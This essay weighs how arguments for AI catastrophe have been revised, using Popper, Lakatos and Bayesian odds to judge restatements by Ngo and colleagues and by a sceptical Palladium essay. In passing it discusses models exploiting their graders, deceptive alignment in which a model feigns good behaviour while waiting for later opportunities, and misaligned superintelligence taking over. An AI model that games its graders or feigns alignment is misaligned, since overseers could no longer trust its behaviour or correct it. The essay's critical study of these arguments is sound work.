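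Other people in the discussion pointed out that a discarded idea may have been a necessary step. Researchers perhaps had to work with utility functions before they could see what was wrong with assuming that every advanced AI would maximise one. This is a good defence of the time they spent, but a useful idea can still be false. A topic can also disappear from the literature without anyone rejecting it, because researchers with salaries and deadlines write about problems they can make progress on.

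Richard Ngo, who later led one of the restatements for deep learning, had tried to list what had changed. He saw more concern about getting an AI to adopt the intended goal and less about self-improvement. More researchers expected a slow takeoff, and there had been serious criticism of the theoretical reasons for expecting AI to maximise something over the long term. He offered three explanations, and thought it unlikely that any one of them accounted for everything:

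- New people entered the field because of the old arguments, came to disagree with them, and developed their own.
- Some of the people who had made the old arguments changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the old arguments, or their proponents had stressed some parts too much, so only the emphasis had changed.

Old documents can help distinguish a change of emphasis from a change of mind. If only the emphasis has changed, the "new" view should already appear in the earlier writing. Yudkowsky's view on takeoff speed meets this standard, because his 2016 list for Caplan allowed for a slow rise nine years before Collier's review. But he told Harris that he would once have put much more emphasis on self-improvement, and by his own account that shift is a change of mind.

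One reader thought the field had mostly changed its emphasis, and explained how successes in narrow areas of AI could have caused this. If taking over the world requires 500 mental abilities, developers are unlikely to build them all, so the argument needs a machine that can improve itself to gain the rest. If it requires only five, developers might build all five directly. The argument then no longer needs self-improvement as a premise, even though nobody has refuted it.

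Ngo saw the arrival of new people and changes of mind as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. An early advocate of the field objected that some of both would happen even if the field was important, so only more than the expected amount should count against it. Ngo answered that the expected amount isn't a special threshold. He had found more changes than he had thought there were, so his opinion of the original arguments had fallen from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and his confidence in the field had fallen slightly. The advocate then realised that Ngo meant someone who learns that they had underestimated the amount of change, while the advocate had been thinking of someone who had never considered the subject.

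In both situations, we should compare how likely that amount of change would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if it were not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field studying a real danger has a 70% chance of moderate change and a 20% chance of drastic change, while a field studying an imaginary danger has a 45% chance of moderate change and a 50% chance of drastic change. Finding moderate change would then multiply the odds that the danger is real by about 1.6, which should make us slightly more confident that it is. Finding drastic change would multiply them by 0.4. The fact that the arguments changed is therefore weak evidence either way, and we have to look at the changes themselves.

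### Popper and Lakatos on saving a theory

Scientists often change a theory to fit an awkward fact, and the philosopher Karl Popper tried to say when they may. He accepted that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always blame the instruments or add an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that reconciles the theory with the observations. So Popper (1959) proposed, in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that scientists should accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole theory easier to refute, by ruling out more than the theory did before.

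The discovery of Neptune illustrates the rule. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, they kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They could then calculate where this planet had to be, so observers could have looked there and found nothing. In 1846 observers found the planet.

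Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if people introduce it to explain one difficulty and cannot test it in any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a case from chemistry. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but then they found that some things get heavier when they burn. Defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, which removed the difficulty but clashed with what people knew about other substances.

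The astronomers wanted to save Newton's theory as much as the chemists wanted to save phlogiston. The two groups differed in what they added to their theories, so wanting to save a conclusion doesn't by itself make a repair bad.

People can also be too quick to call a repair ad hoc. Popper's own example of an ad hoc repair was the contraction hypothesis of Lorentz and FitzGerald, which says that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move. It explained why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light. Popper thought it had no other testable consequences. The philosopher John Worrall lists it among the standard examples of ad hoc repair but adds that the label is incorrect, as Adolf Grünbaum had shown. A critic of an AI argument could easily make the same mistake by dismissing a new premise before working out what else would follow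 from it.

Imre Lakatos, who began as a follower of Popper, thought we should judge whole research programmes rather than one version of a theory at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a research programme as a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts something surprising and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions fail.

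Newton's programme was progressive because Edmond Halley used it to calculate when and where a comet would return, and the comet came back on schedule decades later. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained each failure afterwards.

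A respectable repair can still be wrong. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and it was as reasonable to suppose that an unseen body was the cause as it had been for Uranus, but there seems to be no such body. Astronomers kept Newton's theory anyway until Einstein's replaced it, and Lakatos thought they were right to. He also thought scientists could wait a long time for a repair to succeed, but people who have to decide what to do about AI can't wait as long as astronomers sometimes have. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody detected this until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory.

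In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the AI risk programme is something like the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would be a catastrophe. The protective belt includes assumptions about takeoff speed and about how developers give an AI its goals. Defenders have changed the belt a great deal, but those changes alone don't make the programme degenerate if some of the new versions lead to new predictions.

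Nobody can safely test the central prediction, so support for the programme has to come from smaller ones, such as the prediction that models will learn to exploit their graders. A smaller prediction gives a reason to prefer one side only if sceptics would not have made it too.

Sceptics have the same problem. In another exchange, a commenter told someone demanding falsifiable predictions from his opponents that they could fairly demand the same of him. In the 2020 discussion, Ofer asked the sceptic for an example of a future AI system or behaviour that should persuade people to work much harder on safety. The sceptic replied that there would be no single moment for panic, because the transition would be gradual. That reply gives nobody a way to find out that the optimism was mistaken. But the sceptic also expected small disasters to come before large ones and make developers more careful,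 a prediction that events could refute.

Some parts of the AI argument are philosophical and make almost no predictions. *Magic of ad hoc solutions* offers a definition that covers philosophy as well as science, on which a solution is ad hoc if it has no explanation behind it or does not diagnose the problem. For example, we could deal with the paradoxical sentence "This sentence is false" by banning it, but that would not explain what was wrong with it. By this standard, answering every report of a well-behaved model with "it's only pretending" is ad hoc. A better answer would explain why training might produce pretence, as Ngo and colleagues did when they described a system that values later opportunities enough to wait for them.

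### The comparison with a flawed proof

In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel described how someone could see the gaps in the classic arguments and still be drawn to them. A mathematician who finds a mistake in a proof may reasonably think there is something right about the proof. Perhaps it doesn't need the faulty assumption, or another assumption could replace it, or someone could fill the gap.

*Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue by Lakatos, deals with this problem. A teacher presents a proof that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But one student produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student demands that the teacher surrender. The teacher refuses, comparing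 the proof to Columbus's voyage, which didn't reach India but did discover something interesting. The teacher says the proof is still valuable because it breaks the original conjecture into smaller ones that people can examine separately.

One way to repair the theorem is to restrict it to solids without hollows or holes. This repair is legitimate, and it is easy to see because the theorem's wording has changed. But defenders of an argument about AI can retreat from "catastrophe is the likely result" to "catastrophe is a serious possibility" and still call it the same argument.

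The comparison with a proof fails once somebody has made the repair. Other mathematicians can check every line of a repaired proof, and so can a computer if someone writes it in a suitable formal language, so it doesn't matter how badly the author wanted the theorem to be true. People can check just as thoroughly whether the conclusion of an argument about AI follows from its premises, but those premises are about companies, training methods and machines that don't exist yet, and checking the logic can't make them certain.

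A mathematician's hunch that someone will be able to fill a gap in a proof also deserves more trust than a similar hunch about an argument concerning superintelligence. Mathematicians have seen many gaps and learned which ones people managed to fill. Nobody has that sort of experience with arguments about superintelligence.

### Counting premises and attempts

Because the premises of an AI argument are uncertain, each premise that a repair adds lowers the chance that all of them are true. Suppose an argument has three premises, each with an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. A critic then shows that the conclusion doesn't follow without two more premises, each with a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.8³ × 0.7², or about 25%.

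The repair didn't halve the probability of the conclusion, even though the figure fell from 51% to 25%. The conclusion didn't follow from the original three premises, so 51% was neither its probability nor a minimum for it. It does follow from the five premises of the repaired argument, so its probability is at least 25%. It could be higher, because the conclusion might also be true for some other reason.

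An honest repair often improves an argument but makes it look weaker. Someone who only wants to rescue the conclusion will be tempted to leave the extra premises unstated, or to combine several into one and give it a generous 70% probability. Critics can also misleadingly make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring the other ways it could come true, which was part of Harms's complaint about Bentham's Bulldog.

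The number of repairs people have tried also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The researchers found several strong correlations. With so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance, so the strong ones, picked out afterwards, were poor evidence of a real connection.

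The same can happen with arguments. Suppose that if a conclusion is false, each attempt to repair the argument for it has a 20% chance of passing review. After five independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Suppose also that if the conclusion is true, each attempt has a 60% chance of passing, so that after five attempts the chance is about 99%. How much a successful repair should affect us then depends on what else we know:

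| What the reader learns | Effect on the odds that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|
| There was one attempt, and it passed | Multiplied by 3 |
| At least one of five attempts passed | Multiplied by about 1.5 |
| One of five attempts passed and four failed | Multiplied by about 0.2 |

In the last row, four failures by capable people count against the conclusion if good arguments are much easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones. This may be surprising, because one refuted argument is hardly a reason to reject a conclusion. A defender who mentions only the successful version makes the evidence look 16 times as favourable as it would if readers knew about the failures.

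Real attempts are not independent. People who write a new version have usually read the objections to the old one, which is a good reason to expect an improvement. But if every version goes to reviewers with the same blind spots, a mistake that gets past them once will probably get past them again.

There is some reason to worry about who reviews a restated argument. The forum discussion began with an essay about how people come to know the arguments for AI risk so well. Those who find the first few arguments unconvincing tend to stop reading, so after several rounds most of the remaining experts are believers, as would happen with almost any cause. The people best qualified to review a restatement are therefore mostly people whom an earlier version persuaded. Garfinkel also argued in a set of slides that if the community failed to notice important problems with the classic arguments until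 recently, it should worry about its ability to assess the new ones.

### Readers who cannot check the premises

Most people who read about AI risk can't judge a claim about reinforcement learning for themselves. But they can often see who is making it, and this is some evidence.

Suppose a reader gives a conclusion a 20% chance of being true, then learns that its committed defenders have repaired the argument for it. Such people are good at finding repairs, so say they would produce a respectable one 95% of the time if the conclusion were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The reader's odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.95/0.8 gives about 0.30, which is a probability of about 23%, so the repair is very weak evidence for the conclusion.

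Now suppose the repair, which might be word for word the same, comes from someone with no stake in the conclusion. That person would offer a repair 60% of the time if the conclusion were true and 15% of the time if it were false. The odds become 0.25 × 0.6/0.15 = 1, so the probability rises to 50%.

This reader would learn more if the committed defenders failed. If even they couldn't produce a respectable repair, the odds would be multiplied by 0.05/0.2, and the probability would fall to about 6%. The same calculation applies to sceptics and to a company with a financial stake in the answer.

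Readers rely less on an arguer's motives once they can examine the premises. A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher helps explain why, by showing that how someone arrived at a theory can be good evidence about it. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, including heads for the last toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both predict heads for the last toss, but we should trust the second person much more, because 99 correct predictions are very unlikely to be luck.

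Marc Lange changed one detail of the coin-toss example, making the 99 results alternate strictly between tails and heads. Both people predict that the pattern will continue. It hardly matters which of them saw the tosses before forming a theory, because everyone can see the pattern. In the original example, we needed to know how the theory came about only because we couldn't see for ourselves what supported it.

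The same applies to a repaired argument. If its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true regardless of what anyone hoped. Even a partial check makes motive matter less. Suppose our two readers, who start at 23% and 50%, each examine the argument and get a favourable result that is 9 times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. They move to about 73% and 90%. If the result is 99 times as likely, they move to about 97% and 99%, and who wrote the repair no longer makes much difference.

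Knowing an author's motive still helps a checker decide where to look. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people who adjust a theory to fit known facts may be poor judges of how natural the adjustment is, and that their colleagues may see its faults more clearly. Checking the stated premises also won't reveal evidence the author left out.

### Four tests for a repair

These considerations suggest four things to look for when somebody restates an argument:

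- **Disclosure.** The person says what has changed and, ideally, which earlier versions failed.
- **Separate support.** There is a reason to believe the new premise that somebody with no view about the conclusion could accept. Epstein's rule that an added premise should be more plausible than the conclusion has a similar purpose.
- **Risk.** The new premise rules something out, so that people could discover that it is false.
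- **No restored credit.** Confidence that rested on the old argument doesn't come back just because a new argument has the same conclusion.

Disclosing changes to an argument is harder when there is no agreed original. Before turning to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the founders of Mechanize complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no single text that unites it and no standard argument to answer. Defenders can hardly list every departure from an argument with no official version, but they can say which version they used to believe.

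Separate support has to come from evidence that didn't dictate the choice of the premise. Worrall uses the example of physicists who measured the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. That pattern supports the calculated wavelength only if we already have other reasons to think that light is a wave. Similarly, suppose someone sees that chatbots understand people well and changes "AI won't understand our values" to "AI will understand our values but not care about them". The chatbots' understanding fits the new premise, but that is why the person chose it, so it is no evidence that AI won't care. (MIRI, of course, had distinguished understanding from caring long before GPT-4.)

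The rule about credit is perhaps the easiest to break without noticing. Suppose an argument persuades someone to raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 50%, and then turns out to be unsound. Without other evidence, they should return to 10%. If a later argument is good enough by itself to triple the odds, they should then move to 25%. Someone who thinks "they've fixed the argument" and goes back to 50% is still counting support from the unsound one.

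One listener to the Garfinkel interview estimated the chance of a takeoff in under six months this century, given certain assumptions about safety work and the state of the world. The estimate was probably about 50% immediately after reading *Superintelligence*, between 10% and 30% just before the interview, and between 5% and 20% after it. A good new argument about gradual loss of control should make this listener more worried about AI, but it would be no reason to raise this estimate, which covers only a sudden takeoff.

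### A restatement by defenders

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann do well on disclosure, since they say where they depart from earlier arguments and which parts of their own are informal. They also diagnose a real problem, which Garfinkel had raised in his 2018 talk. He objected that in the classic stories people first build a very capable machine and then give it a goal, whereas in machine learning they specify a goal or some feedback first and the system becomes capable gradually. Ngo and colleagues remove this mismatch by starting from training and asking what goals it would produce.

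Some premises in these arguments have more independent support than others. Almost anyone can accept that human raters make mistakes and sometimes reward answers that only look good. The premise that systems will learn goals that reach far beyond their training has less support, because one piece of evidence for it, InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French, fits a hopeful conclusion just as well.

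Some premises are also riskier than others, meaning that evidence could more easily count against them. The claim that systems will learn to exploit what they know about their graders could have failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3. Those experiments supported it, but a student later found no such effect in Olmo, and a risky premise should be open to both kinds of result. Deceptive alignment is a much less risky premise, because we would expect both an honest model and a deceptive one to behave well in every test. Researchers could make it riskier by saying what they would find inside a deceptive model but not inside an honest one.

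Their argument doesn't need a sudden jump in capability, so evidence that models exploit their graders gives no new support to the old reasons for expecting one.

### A restatement by a sceptic

Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* restates the argument from the other side. According to this critical essay, the argument relies on these premises:

- Superintelligence is possible in principle and practical to build.
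- It would be more or less all-powerful compared with people.
- It would be unfriendly to humanity by default.
- A very difficult engineering programme could align it with human values.
- Current research and development methods can produce it.
- Recent chatbots are a major step towards it.

A critic's restatement needs the same tests, but for the opposite reason: the critic's additions may make the argument easier to reject. The essay fairly calls its account a rough sketch and sends readers to Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book for the full argument. But its list doesn't separate what those authors argued from what the critic added. For example, it includes evidence from recent chatbots, which Bostrom could not have relied on in 2014.

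Some separate evidence supports attributing the premise about chatbots to people who are worried *now*. One commenter in the argument over Barnett's dilemma thought deep learning had mainly changed how soon people expect AGI, and many campaigners treat recent progress as a reason for urgency. The premise that alignment is difficult but possible also makes sense as part of a case for funding research. The critic is writing about a strategy, so both premises may belong in the essay. But neither is needed for the claim that a superintelligence would be disastrous by default, and the danger would be greater if alignment were impossible.

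If someone gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the three extra premises lower the chance that all of them are true from about 51% to about 26%.

The attribution could turn out to be false, and we could check it by asking people who fear superintelligence whether they would stop fearing it if chatbots proved to be a dead end. Some would presumably worry less about the next ten years, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky reached their conclusion before today's chatbots existed and would have little reason to give it up.

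Critics can also claim credit they haven't earned. If progress in chatbots had stalled, the premise about them would have failed, removing a good reason for urgency. But critics would still have been wrong to say that events had refuted *Superintelligence*.
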